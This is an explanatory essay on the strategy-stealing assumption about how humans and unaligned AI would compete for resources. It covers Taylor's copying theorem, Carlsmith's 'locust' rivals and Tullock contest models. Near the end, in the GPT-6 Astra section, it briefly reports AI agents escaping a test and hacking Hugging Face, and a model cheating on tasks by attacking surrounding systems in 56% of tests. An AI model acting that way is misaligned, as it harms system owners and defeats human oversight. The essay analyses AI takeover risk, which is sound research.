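Wei Dai argued that Christiano shouldn't treat the assumption as a default yet. An AI that respects its users' current wishes will also respect their mistakes, which an unaligned AI can exploit. Dai wrote that it is unjustified to expect strategy-stealing to succeed until someone explains in detail how an aligned AI could avoid this and still compete.

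Shah's doubts are about the starting point. If people have solved alignment, control 99% of resources and don't fight among themselves, he thinks they will probably keep at least 99%. But he mostly worries about futures in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy the AI anyway, where he expects unaligned AI to end up with most of the resources. He can imagine Christiano's starting point arising if many AI systems developed gradually, people had mostly solved alignment, and a few unaligned systems appeared by accident or through malice.

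According to *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), the game-theoretic notion basically never applies directly to the situations where people mention it. The author thinks it is practically impossible to make the assumption true, because it would require solving many other problems first, but still uses the term as a tool for thinking about competition, including cases where nobody steals a strategy.

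One reader commented under the same post that the assumption is "more-or-less totally false" and not worth spending time on, but thought Christiano's post was great in its details and wanted to change only the conclusion. So the two agree on much of the list of failures and disagree about how much of the assumption is left after accounting for them. Starting from equal shares and correcting for each failure makes sense if the failures are few and small, but the corrections matter more than the starting point if the failures are many and large.

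Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption could fail even if alignment were solved. An agent that wants only to expand as fast as possible might outcompete people who want to enjoy some of what they gain, even if both have equally capable AI systems that do exactly what they are told. People can't copy that agent completely without giving up what they wanted the resources for.

More recent critics complain that people often cite the assumption as if it were a theorem, although Christiano stated it hesitantly. Others reply that they mostly use it to ask why one side couldn't copy the other's advantage in a particular situation, and how large that advantage is.

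## A theorem about majorities that copy

One step in Christiano's reasoning is a theorem, although the strategy-stealing assumption itself is not. Suppose an AI has 1% of the resources and people split the other 99% equally among 99 groups. If each group can do as well as the AI, people should keep 99% on average. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proved a general version of this step for a simplified model in which players compete for shares of a fixed total. In her proof, which extends an older result about two players, the majority copies the minority's strategy.

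### Two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. The game is symmetric if both players have the same options and swapping their choices swaps their results. Rock-paper-scissors is both zero-sum and symmetric if the loser pays the winner a dollar. The players choose at the same time and may use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities.

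A symmetric zero-sum game is worth zero to both players. The post *nash equilibria of symmetric zero sum games* explains that if one player were doing worse, they could copy the other's strategy and get zero.

This assumes that the player knows what to copy. John von Neumann's minimax theorem removes this assumption. The lecture notes *Von Neumann's Minimax theorem with proof* (2017) state the theorem for any finite table of payoffs. Under it, a player who has to announce a mixed strategy first can guarantee the same average as a player who hears the opponent's strategy before choosing. The player who hears the strategy can copy it and average zero, so the player who announces first can guarantee an average of zero too. *Symmetric zero-sum two-person game* (Gass and Harris, 2001) states that the two players also have the same optimal strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, this means playing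 each option a third of the time.

### Taylor's model

Taylor's model allows any number of players and includes a hidden fact about the world, which she calls *X*. Each player picks an action from the same list without knowing *X*. The players then receive shares that depend on *X* and on everyone's actions. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to 1, so Taylor calls this a unit-sum game.

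A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its policy gives the probability of each combination of actions its members might take. If each of 100 players represents 1% of the world's resources, an owner of 30% of those resources is a coalition of 30 players.

The hidden fact comes from an example in Taylor's earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*. Suppose the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, nobody knows which, and each solar panel can absorb only one of the two colours. An AI that buys panels for its user may not know which colour the user expects. But if 60% of the panels that everyone buys absorb green, the AI can spend 60% of the user's budget on green panels and 40% on blue ones, without predicting the colour itself. The user then produces the same share of the world's energy whichever colour the sun turns.

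A unit-sum game is symmetric if swapping any two players' actions also swaps their shares and leaves everyone else's share unchanged. Taylor's formula for this contains an error. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, found the same error in a 1986 economics paper. When the formula rearranges three or more players, it doesn't always move each player's action with them, so it can equate the share of a player who chose red with the share of one who chose blue. Taken literally, it requires all players to get equal shares in every outcome, which makes the theorem trivial. Ham also proves that applying the formula only to swaps of two players gives the intended meaning, and Taylor's proof needs only those swaps.

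### Groups of the minority's size

Let *k* be a whole number greater than 1, and suppose a coalition has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players. Taylor's theorem is that if the coalition knows the other players' policy, it has a policy that gets it at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total on average, whatever *X* is.

1. Suppose the minority has *m* players. The majority has at least *k* − 1 times as many, so it can form *k* − 1 groups of *m* players, perhaps with some players left over.
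2. Each group chooses its actions at random using the minority's policy, independently of the other groups. The leftover players can do anything.
3. The minority and the groups that copy it make *k* groups that all behave alike. Swapping the minority with any of the others changes nothing, so by symmetry all *k* groups get the same average share, for every *X*.
4. These *k* equal shares add up to at most 1, so the minority gets at most 1/*k* on average. The majority gets everything else.

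If the other players belong to several coalitions, the proof treats them as a single minority.

With 100 players, the theorem gives these guarantees:

| Majority and minority | Groups that copy | Players left over | Majority's guaranteed average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 and 1 | 99 groups of 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 97 and 3 | 32 groups of 3 | 1 | about 96.97% |
| 70 and 30 | 2 groups of 30 | 10 | two thirds |
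| 66 and 34 | 1 group of 34 | 32 | one half |
| 60 and 40 | 1 group of 40 | 20 | one half |

The first row is Christiano's example. The majority is sure of its full share only if it divides evenly into groups of the minority's size. Otherwise the guarantee is lower, but the difference is tiny when the minority is small. The difference is largest when the minority has slightly more than a third of the players, because the majority then has slightly too few players to form two groups.

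A coalition with fewer than half of the players has no such guarantee. Taylor shows this with a game in which everyone names a number and the players who named the most popular one split the total. Suppose there are 100 players and 100 numbers, and 51 players secretly agree on a random number. Each of the other 49 has a 1 in 100 chance of naming it, so together they get less than 1% on average. Agreeing on a number themselves wouldn't help them, because 51 votes beat 49.

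### Three players who lose to two

A majority can end up with less than its share even if it plays as well as possible. A LessWrong post replying to Taylor gives an example with five players. Each chooses red or blue. Everyone who chose the more common colour pays a dollar, and the others split the money. If all five choose the same colour, nobody pays.

Two of the players form a coalition and choose different colours. The other three have two options:

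- They all choose the same colour, say blue. One member of the pair is then the only player on red and collects four dollars. The other member pays one, so the pair gains three dollars and the three players lose three.
- They split two to one. Three players are now on one colour and two on the other. The two winners, one from each coalition, get $1.50 each. The pair gains 50 cents after paying its own dollar, and the three players lose 50 cents.

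The three players lose even if they see the pair's choices before making their own.

To turn the payments into shares, we add a dollar to each player's result and divide by five. Everyone who paid now has a share of 0, and the winners share the total equally. The three players get nothing if they all choose the same colour. If they split between colours, each coalition has one winner, so the three players get half. They make up 60% of the players, and half is exactly what Taylor's theorem guarantees them, so nobody can improve the guarantee for a majority of this size.

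The other guarantees in the table are also the best possible. Suppose 100 players choose among 34 colours, and the players on the least popular colour split the total. If colours tie for least popular, the players on all of them share it. A minority of 34 puts one member on each colour. Putting three players on every colour would take 102 players, so each winning colour has at most two, and at least one of them is in the minority. The minority therefore gets at least half, leaving at most half for the other 66 players. With 30 colours and a minority of 30, each winning colour has at most three players, so the minority gets at least a third.

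### Where the missing share goes

In the five-player game, two of the three players can copy the pair by choosing one red and one blue. Each colour then has two players, and whichever one the fifth player chooses becomes the more common, so the fifth player always loses.

The minority's plan takes two people, so the fifth player can't copy it without a partner. The proof guarantees equal shares only to the minority and the groups that copy it, and the leftover players may end up with nothing.

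Whatever the leftover players lose is split equally among all the groups, including the minority. In the five-player game, each pair gets half of the fifth player's proportional share of 20%, so the minority rises from 40% to 50% and the majority falls from 60% to 50%. With 70 players against 30, the leftover players' 10% is split three ways, and the minority rises from 30% to a third.

The three players lose, but not because they are the majority. With seven players and the same rules, a coalition of four beats the other three because it can form two pairs with nobody left over. With three players, a coalition of two gets everything by choosing different colours, since the third player always matches one of them.

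Two of the three players also have a reason to leave their coalition. If they choose different colours and keep their winnings to themselves, they finish ahead, and their former partner bears the whole loss. The theorem treats a coalition as a single player, so it doesn't cover how the members divide their winnings.

### What the majority has to know

In Taylor's result, the majority chooses its policy after learning the minority's. It needs to know how likely the minority is to take each action, but not which action the minority takes.

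In a finite game, the majority does not need this knowledge if it knows *X*, or at least how likely each possible *X* is, and the minority knows no more. We can then average the shares over *X* and treat the two sides as playing a two-player game with a fixed total. By Taylor's theorem, the majority has a good enough reply to every policy of the minority, so by the minimax theorem it has a single policy that is good enough against all of them.

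The minimax theorem doesn't establish how closely the majority has to cooperate to carry out this policy. Against a minority of one, the majority's members can choose independently. Nash proved that every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same mixed strategy and no player can do better by changing strategy alone. If such a game is unit-sum and has 100 players, each gets 1% of the total payoff on average at this equilibrium. If 99 people play the equilibrium strategy, an AI with the remaining 1% of the resources can't average more than 1% of the payoff.

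The same reasoning works for larger minorities if each group of the minority's size is treated as one player. It can also work when the set of actions is infinite. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) proves that such an equilibrium exists in symmetric games with a constant total and certain infinite sets of actions.

A majority that coordinates can sometimes get more than its share. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) compares coalitions whose members can make their random choices together with coalitions whose members have to make them separately. In one example, three players each choose one or two, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them a dollar. If two players both follow a single coin toss, they win an average of a dollar per game from the third.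 If they have to toss separate coins, no choice of probabilities gives them any advantage.

Shared randomness works only if it stays secret, and Taylor thinks a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Her own theorem avoids this problem because the players have to coordinate only within groups as small as the minority. If the minority can keep its plans secret, another group of the same size might be able to as well.

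### When the minority knows more

The sun example shows what the majority loses when it can't copy the minority's policy. Suppose people have 99 units of money to spend on solar panels and an AI has 1, and they divide the energy in proportion to how many panels of the right colour each has.

If people know how the AI divides its money between green and blue, they can divide theirs the same way and keep 99% of the energy whichever colour the sun turns. If they don't know, but both colours are equally likely, they can spend 49.5 units on each. An AI that puts everything on blue then gets 1/50.5 of the energy, about 2%, if the sun turns blue, and nothing if it turns green. On average it gets just under 1%.

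So people still keep 99% on average, but not in both cases. No fixed split of their money guarantees them 99% if they don't know the AI's choice. If the AI bets everything on blue and the sun turns blue, people keep 99% only if they spent all 99 units on blue panels, and the same is true of green.

Now suppose the AI can work out which colour the sun will turn, and people can't. The AI always buys the right panels and gets about 2% of the energy, twice its share of the money. With ten equally likely colours, it would get about 9%.

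The minimax theorem still applies to this game, but the game is no longer symmetric, because the AI can use a plan that people can't carry out. They may know that the AI's policy is to buy whichever colour the sun will turn, but to copy it they would have to know the colour too, or see the AI's purchases in time.

### When the copier is alone

People might also end up with the smaller part of the resources, in which case copying protects them only under special conditions. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines when a single player facing several opponents in a symmetric game with a fixed total can be sure of an equal share.

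In one of their examples, three players vote 0 or 1. If they don't all agree, the player in the minority loses 1 and the other two gain half each. Everyone voting 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone voting 1. If two players always vote the same way, the third has to vote with them to avoid a loss, and a third player who doesn't know which way they vote can't guarantee that. Tossing a coin loses half a point on average, whether they always vote 0 or always vote 1.

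A single player can be sure of an equal share if all the opponents use the same strategy and the player knows it. The player can copy that strategy, which puts everyone in the same position and gives them the same average. Ge and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary in general. If the opponents play differently from one another, there are games in which no reply gets the player an equal share, even if the player knows exactly what each opponent does.

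They also tested training methods from well-known game-playing AI systems, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. In the voting game, 51% of the two opponents' votes were for 1 and 49% were for 0, so voting 1 was slightly better. The programs trained this way settled on 0 in between 42% and 52% of runs, depending on the version. An algorithm that learned directly from the opponents' votes always settled on 1. So training against copies of itself did not reliably teach a program the better vote against these particular opponents.

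Copying can also work with a delay. Suppose the players repeat the game many times, and in each round the opponents all use the same strategy. Even a player who doesn't understand the game can repeat what one opponent did in the previous round, and will lose at most (*V* + 1)/*T* per round on average, where *T* is the number of rounds and *V* measures how much the changes in the opponents' strategy affect the payoffs. With 1,000 rounds and a *V* of 9, the average loss is at most 0.01 points per round.

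### What the theorem assumes

Taylor's guarantee for majorities depends on four premises:

- The players are interchangeable. Any group of people can take the same actions as an equally large minority, with the same results. But in reality, the best way to gain resources depends on things like where a player is. Taylor therefore suggests reading an action as a way of turning one's own circumstances into a plan, and she says it isn't obvious how to copy a rival's plan in this sense.
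- The total is fixed. If the players could destroy part of it, each group that copies the minority would still do as well as the minority, but all of them might end up with very little.
- The majority knows the minority's policy. In finite games it can instead rely on knowing how likely each state of the world is, provided the minority knows no more than that. The guarantee then holds on average and not in every state.
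- Each group that copies is as well coordinated as the minority. In Christiano's example, this means that each of the 99 groups of people has to manage its 1% of the resources as single-mindedly as the AI manages its own, though the groups don't have to coordinate with one another.

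## Do both sides have the same moves and the same weak points?

Taylor's theorem assumes role symmetry, as Nash's proof does. Competition between people and AI systems has no board we can reflect to show this symmetry, so we have to go through the moves that matter and ask whether both sides can make them equally easily.

### A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a case where the symmetry holds. A utilitarian, who wants as much happiness in the world as possible, competes with an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. As in Christiano's example of the steelworks, their plans differ only in the last step, when the AI makes paperclips and the utilitarian makes happy lives. Until then they invest, trade and fight in the same way, and they could swap places halfway through without changing the plan.

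People don't have to work as well as machines for this to be true. Carlsmith expects biological humans to be uncompetitive at almost every kind of work in the long run, but he separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work and the parents decide what it is for. In the same way, people could leave the investing and fighting to AI systems as capable as their rival's, and decide later what to do with the proceeds. Carlsmith finds this picture strange, and he isn't sure that goals and abilities separate cleanly.

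An audience member objected that some values would lead to completely different behaviour, as with an agent that cares only about solving one extremely hard mathematical problem. Carlsmith agreed that the strategy-stealing assumption is false if it means that all possible values compete equally well. He suggested starting from your own values and looking for rivals that have an advantage over them. He was also unsurprised that the assumption came from people who judge actions by their consequences, since they have the most in common with a paperclip maximiser.

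### Building a smart AI

The utilitarian can match the paperclip maximiser only with an equally capable AI that pursues the utilitarian's goals. Christiano imagines that every sufficiently smart AI ends up pursuing paperclips, whatever its builders intended. Building a really smart AI is then an excellent plan for anyone who wants paperclips, but people with other goals can't easily copy it. In that scenario, the assumption that each side can choose what its AI pursues is false.

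Even if alignment is possible, people might need more resources than an unaligned AI to carry out the same plan. Carlsmith mentions that goodness may be harder to measure than something like clicks, and therefore harder to train an AI to pursue. This may matter little if people need a fixed multiple of the resources and returns are proportional to resources. For example, if aligned AI needs twice the resources for the same result, people's 99 units are equivalent to 49.5, and they still get about 98% of the total against an AI with 1 unit. The loss would be much larger if the extra resources needed slowed people's growth year after year.

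Christiano sees a similar problem with institutions. If large organisations work much better when they pursue something simple, such as a short-term measure of success, then people who value only that measure have an advantage. This worries him less than AI does, because he thinks institutions are still weak at pursuing goals of their own. A company with 10,000 employees may be much smarter than any one person, but most of its influence goes to people as wages and dividends.

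### Human bodies and human opinions

In Hex, nobody can win by hurting the other player. Outside games, a rival can attack the people whose values an AI serves, so the premise that both sides have the same things to defend no longer holds. An aligned AI probably has to keep people alive, because they want to live and because they need time to work out what else they want. A paperclip maximiser could threaten them with an engineered plague or damage the ecosystems they depend on, and if it hasn't made any paperclips yet, they can't threaten those in return.

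Christiano points out that machines have a weakness too, because they depend on complex infrastructure, but he doesn't say whether this is a bigger liability than people's dependence on ecosystems. The comparison is hard because people's own AI systems also need power stations and chip factories. An attack on the electricity supply would therefore hurt both sides, though people survived for most of their history without electricity and a paperclip maximiser couldn't run without it. People could also reduce their own weakness by putting some humans into cold storage and reviving them later. Christiano thinks this would work, but that it almost certainly won't be necessary and that most people would hate a world where it was.

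A rival could also change people's minds. If an AI does whatever its owner wants, persuading the owner is enough to redirect everything the AI controls. A paperclip maximiser doesn't have this weakness, because its goal doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. People could protect themselves by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but Christiano thinks they would find this much harder to accept than physical isolation from dangerous things. An AI that helped its owner recognise manipulation might make these restrictions less necessary, if the owner trusted its warnings.

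### Values that spread easily

A simple message may win supporters more easily than a complicated one. Christiano gives the example of an ideology that says to maximise the complexity of the universe. If it persuades people more easily than subtler values do, its supporters can grow in number, and their opponents can't copy them even with equally good speakers and AI, because the advantage comes from the message itself. This violates the premise that a plan works equally well whatever its user wants.

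Persuasion can shrink a majority without taking its property, because the owners keep their money and change sides. Christiano thinks this matters more than the vulnerability of human bodies, since it can happen before anyone builds powerful AI. He doesn't count every change of mind as a loss, because people can learn from good arguments. But if a brute-force search found an argument that makes people want a more complex universe, he wouldn't conclude that it was fine for them to act on it.

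Protecting your values after your death is even harder. A 16th-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no good way to make later generations share them, and Christiano calls this kind of drift the most obvious way strategy-stealing has failed in the past. He worries about it less than about AI, partly because each generation got its chance to shape the future from the one before and should pass it on. He also expects machines to eventually make most decisions, which would make the handover between generations optional. Carlsmith adds that a rival who doesn't care what its successors want doesn't have to devote resources to preventing this drift, as others do.

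### Scruples and laws

Role symmetry also requires that both sides be willing to make the same moves. Suppose Red refuses to play on B or C on the 2×2 Hex board. That leaves only A and D, which don't touch, so Red can never win. The board is still symmetric, but Red can no longer use Blue's replies.

A paperclip maximiser would lie, cheat and steal if that helped, while good people often wouldn't. If the most effective way to gain power involved a lot of suffering or tyranny, people could use it too, but unlike the paperclip maximiser, they would have to count the harm as a loss even if they won. Carlsmith is reluctant to take comfort from the success of liberal economies, because about a hundred years of history is a small sample of possible political systems. An agent that never stops to ask whether its plan is cruel may also have an advantage, even if it would have rejected the plan on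 reflection.

Christiano tentatively expects scruples to make little difference overall, because he thinks most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gaining resources. If scruples are strong, he thinks strategy-stealing probably fails unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. Scruples can also be useful, since people tend to trade with partners they trust. But Carlsmith doubts that competition would reward much kindness to the weak.

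### Locusts

Carlsmith thinks the hardest case is rivals who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He calls them locusts. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. Locusts violate the premise that both sides want resources for some further purpose and therefore don't want to waste them.

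Bargaining can help with a paperclip maximiser because waste leaves it with fewer paperclips. Suppose the utilitarian and the paperclip maximiser will each reach five galaxies whether both hurry or both go slowly, but hurrying burns 90% of the material. Each ends up with half a galaxy's worth of material if both hurry, and five galaxies' worth if both go slowly. Going slowly alone might be a mistake, because a hurrying rival could take more galaxies, but both would gain from an enforceable agreement to slow down.

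A locust gains nothing from this agreement, because it wants to burn the galaxies quickly and the agreement would prevent that. It wouldn't gain from an agreement to limit an arms race either. A paperclip maximiser would rather put fewer resources into weapons if its rival does too, but Carlsmith's locusts like building weapons for their own sake. People could offer a locust some galaxies to burn if it left the others alone. It might accept if it expected to lose a fight, so people would still need to be strong enough to win one.

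People could copy a locust exactly, but then they would also burn the galaxies they wanted to use. They would hold as much territory as the locust, but both would have hardly any flexible influence, so Christiano's assumption might still be true as he worded it. People would still lose most of what they had hoped to get from keeping 99% of the resources.

How much this matters depends partly on whether defending a galaxy is easier than taking one. A commenter on the transcript of Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence is easier in most respects, and estimated that ignoring locusts would lose roughly 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are that defence is easier. He also doesn't think people could count on being smarter than locusts, because a locust has to build spaceships and solve new problems in competition with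 others, and the most worrying locusts are superintelligent.

Carlsmith admits that his argument is a little unfair because he chooses the rival's values. He picks an agent that wants the very thing everyone else would like to bargain away, and real competition might never produce such an agent. His reply to an audience question about half-locusts is more worrying. An agent that begins to want power for its own sake may gain a small advantage each time it cares less about anything else, so competition could gradually push agents in that direction.

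### What a majority can do

The strategy-stealing assumption can also fail in people's favour. Carlsmith's rivals might have scruples too, or something fragile to protect. But the majority's largest advantage comes from its size, whatever it values. It can ban a minority's plan, seize the equipment or shut down an AI, and the minority can't do the same to the majority unless it first becomes stronger. Role symmetry fails here too, this time to the minority's disadvantage, as it does for the 49 players in Taylor's number-naming game.

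The power to stop a minority could make up for several of the majority's disadvantages. A majority with scruples can outlaw the methods it refuses to use. Christiano suggests that a majority could also tax savers to recover some of what it loses to rivals who save more. Suppose an AI saves its whole unit and people save only a tenth of their 99 units. The AI then owns 1 of the 10.9 units saved, about 9%. To bring the AI back to 1%, a tax on all savings, including people's, would have to take about 89% of them and invest the money for people.

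Nobody can bargain with a locust over speed, so the best option is probably to stop it, either by forbidding anyone to create one or by keeping it from growing large enough to be dangerous. Carlsmith discusses limits on space settlement, reproduction, technology and military power. He finds them frightening, and they remind him of the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The people who enforce such limits might become tyrants or create a world in which nothing new can grow. They would also have to foresee threats for a very long time without losing control of their own institutions.

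Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this, at least against locusts. One audience member asked what would happen if a civilisation limited itself and then met aliens who hadn't. Carlsmith replied that the civilisation would lose or get caught in a wasteful arms race. He guesses that life is so rare that no aliens are close enough to meet.

### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

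Rules that stop a dangerous minority can also take moves away from everyone else. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) described such rules for GPT-6 Astra, a model that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wanted to prevent criminals from using the model for attacks and the model from attacking systems without permission.

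OpenAI therefore limited Astra's most advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to approved defenders. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the version for everyone else can review code and fix flaws, but refuses to write a program that proves a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defence.

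An attacker may not face these limits. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that users can remove the model's safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel at a disadvantage against attackers who do this, even with the access OpenAI gives approved defenders. In Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, a software executive gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said Hugging Face defended itself with open models when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked it in the summer of 2026, because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier models.

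Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that a special version of GPT-5.6 answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, while the ordinary version answered 1.5%. Approved defenders could get the ordinary version without its outer safeguards, but it still answered only 2%, so nearly all the refusals came from the model itself. People who follow the rules can therefore have fewer moves than people who don't, even when the best model belongs to a company that wants to help defenders. The case doesn't show that this disadvantage is unavoidable, because OpenAI chose the limits and can lift them.

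OpenAI has since given some defenders much more. *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes giving its security models to NATO, the European Union's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. With the models' help, the Polish team found six flaws in a router manufacturer's software, which the manufacturer then fixed. A majority can therefore keep a dangerous move from most people and still use it through defenders it trusts, although a company under attack may not be one of them.

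It is also unclear how much an attacker gains from having no rules. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that strong models should be widely available with monitoring, partly because open models are only a few months behind closed ones. But he also thinks defenders have advantages because they outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can use AI to search it for flaws before they release it.

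Astra is also a small example of an AI with scruples of its own. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible security tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the systems around the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and still solved some of the tasks. But the two models weren't competing, so the test doesn't show how an AI that refuses to cheat would do against one that cheats.

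## Does a share of resources keep its size?

Even if an unaligned AI and the people competing with it have the same moves and the same scruples, a group with 10% of the world's resources might end up with much more or much less than 10% of the influence. Taylor's theorem protects a majority only if the total is fixed and the majority can split into groups of the minority's size. Nash's proof also needs monotonicity, the condition that an extra stone never hurts its owner. We can test these conditions numerically with a formula that economists use for contests.

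### The Tullock contest

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock modelled lobbying as a game in which several players bid for one prize. In the version that *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* sets out, they all bid at the same time. Nobody gets a bid back, and a bigger bid only improves the chance of winning. If the players bid *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *x*<sub>n</sub>, the first player's chance is

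*x*<sub>1</sub><sup>*r*</sup> / (*x*<sub>1</sub><sup>*r*</sup> + *x*<sub>2</sub><sup>*r*</sup> + … + *x*<sub>n</sub><sup>*r*</sup>)

We can also read the result as the player's share of a divided prize. The two readings are equivalent on average, so here the bids represent resources and the result represents a share of influence.

The exponent *r* sets how much size matters. If *r* is 1, a group with twice the resources of another gets twice the share. If *r* is 2, it gets four times the share, and if *r* is 0.5, only about 1.4 times. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with *r* above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with *r* below 1 "poor-rewarding".

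Formulas of this kind predate Tullock's. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, trace them to a 1958 model of advertising and a 1959 theory of how individuals choose. Economists have since applied them to lawsuits, wars, sports and patent races.

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived the formula from a few basic assumptions, or axioms. In the modern form that Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, gives them, they are:

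- Putting in more raises a contestant's chance, unless that contestant is already certain to win.
- How any group of contestants would divide the prize among themselves doesn't depend on what outsiders put in.
- Multiplying everyone's contribution by the same number changes nothing.
- Contestants who put in the same amount have the same chance.

With three or more contestants, the only continuous formulas that satisfy all four axioms are Tullock's with a positive *r*. The first axiom, monotonicity, and the fourth, role symmetry, are also conditions of Nash's proof, so every Tullock contest meets both.

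The axioms don't determine *r*. Jia and colleagues describe it as a measure of noise. When *r* is close to 0, the contest is almost a lottery with equal chances for everyone, and when *r* is very large, the biggest contributor almost always wins. In one kind of research race, *r* is 1. Each firm runs as many independent experiments as it can afford, and the firm with the best result gets the patent. Every experiment is equally likely to give the best result, so a firm that runs 10% of the experiments wins 10% of the time. Competition for long-run influence may not work like this, and the theory doesn't determine its *r*.

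### One block against many

Let an AI hold 10% of the world's resources and use them as a single block. People hold the other 90%. This table shows the AI's share of influence for three ways in which people could organise themselves:

| People's 90% | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 separate units of 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% | 91.7% |
| Nine blocks of 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One block of 90% | 25% | 10% | 1.2% |

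If *r* is 2, the AI's weight in the formula is 10², or 100. Each small human unit has a weight of 0.1², or 0.01, so all 900 together have a weight of 9. The AI therefore gets 100/109 of the influence, about 92%, although people own nine times as much. If the same people form one block, their weight is 90², or 8,100, and the AI gets about 1%.

In this example, an extra unit of resources always raises its owner's share, and if the owner is a person, it also raises people's combined share. Monotonicity therefore holds, and people lose share in the first row because they don't form groups as large as the AI.

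How people organise doesn't matter if *r* is 1. Yu proves that, among Tullock contests, moving resources between two contestants leaves everyone else's share unchanged only if *r* is 1.

Pooling everything isn't always best. If *r* is 0.5, the AI gets 25% against a single human block, more than it gets against nine smaller ones. The AI can gain by splitting up too. If it divides into 100 units of 0.1% while people stay in nine blocks, it gets about 53%, and people have to split into 900 units to bring it back to 10%.

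So people who don't know *r* can protect themselves by forming blocks as large as the AI's. Taylor's proof uses this grouping, and her theorem allows any symmetric rules, so it covers every *r*. If the blocks are all some other size, some value of *r* gives the AI more than 10%. People who know that *r* is above 1 can do better by forming larger blocks.

The small units wouldn't all have to agree at once. Suppose *r* is 2 and 100 of the 900 small units unite while the others do nothing. The new block and the AI each get about 48%, and the other 800 units share less than 4%. Each member of the block gets almost five times an even share of the world's influence, so others have a strong reason to form blocks of their own.

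### Lotteries and shared control

Forming a bloc may be easier for AIs than for people. Christiano worries that AIs are especially likely to have goals that are easy to write down exactly. Two AIs with such goals could agree on a compromise between them and then act as one. People mostly can't describe what they want so precisely, so they would have to pool their resources first, with some way of sharing control, and decide later how to use them.

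He suggests that people could hold lotteries. If 100 people each own 0.1% of the world's resources, they could draw lots and give the winner control of all 10%. Each then has a 1% chance of controlling a block as large as the AI's. If all 900 units do this and *r* is 2, each unit's expected influence is 0.1%, about eleven times what it would get alone. People could also pool their resources now and hold the lottery later, which would give them time to become wiser and make bargains before anyone knows who will win.

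A group that doesn't want a single winner could fairly divide what it earns, then negotiate how to use it. It could also let members vote to overrule certain uses of the common resources, give different kinds of authority to different bodies, or rely on people everyone trusts.

These arrangements work much better among people who want similar things, or at least trust each other to behave decently. A lottery is a bad idea if the winner might do something terrible, or demand concessions for not doing it. Christiano still expects the problem to be manageable, because people's losses can't exceed what a large coalition gains in efficiency, and he thinks the available ways of sharing control are adequate. In the table, though, acting as one block takes the AI from 10% to 92%, so his optimism depends partly on *r* not being far above 1.

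### Whether a lead compounds

Tullock's formula takes everyone's resources as given, but resources also grow. If every group's resources grow by the same percentage each year, an AI with 10% of the total keeps 10%. Its share changes if its resources grow faster or slower than the others'. If being ahead makes a group grow faster, its lead compounds.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the "dominance doctrine", the belief that AI research will work this way. On this view, once AI systems do all the research on AI, the pace of progress depends only on how good the best systems are at it. The leader's systems improve themselves faster than anyone else's, so even a small lead grows at an increasing rate and becomes impossible to close.

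The first step of this argument requires progress to keep producing further progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works out conditions for this in a model of automated research. Growth slows if each round of progress enables less research than the next round requires. More capable AI researchers alone can't produce exponential growth in this model, because a lab can run only a fixed number of them on its computers unless the software also becomes more efficient. Growth also slows if some essential tasks still need people.

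The same delay can give a leader very different shares of resources. Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's present position six months later. The leader's relative advantage then increases if the growth rate is rising and shrinks if it is falling, even though the follower stays six months behind.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives an example of accelerating growth. A leading country takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. It covers the first half of this range in about 15 months and the second half in about three. The follower starts six months behind, a gap of about 6% of the range. If it stayed six months behind, it would be less than halfway when the leader finished, and the gap would have grown to more than half the range.

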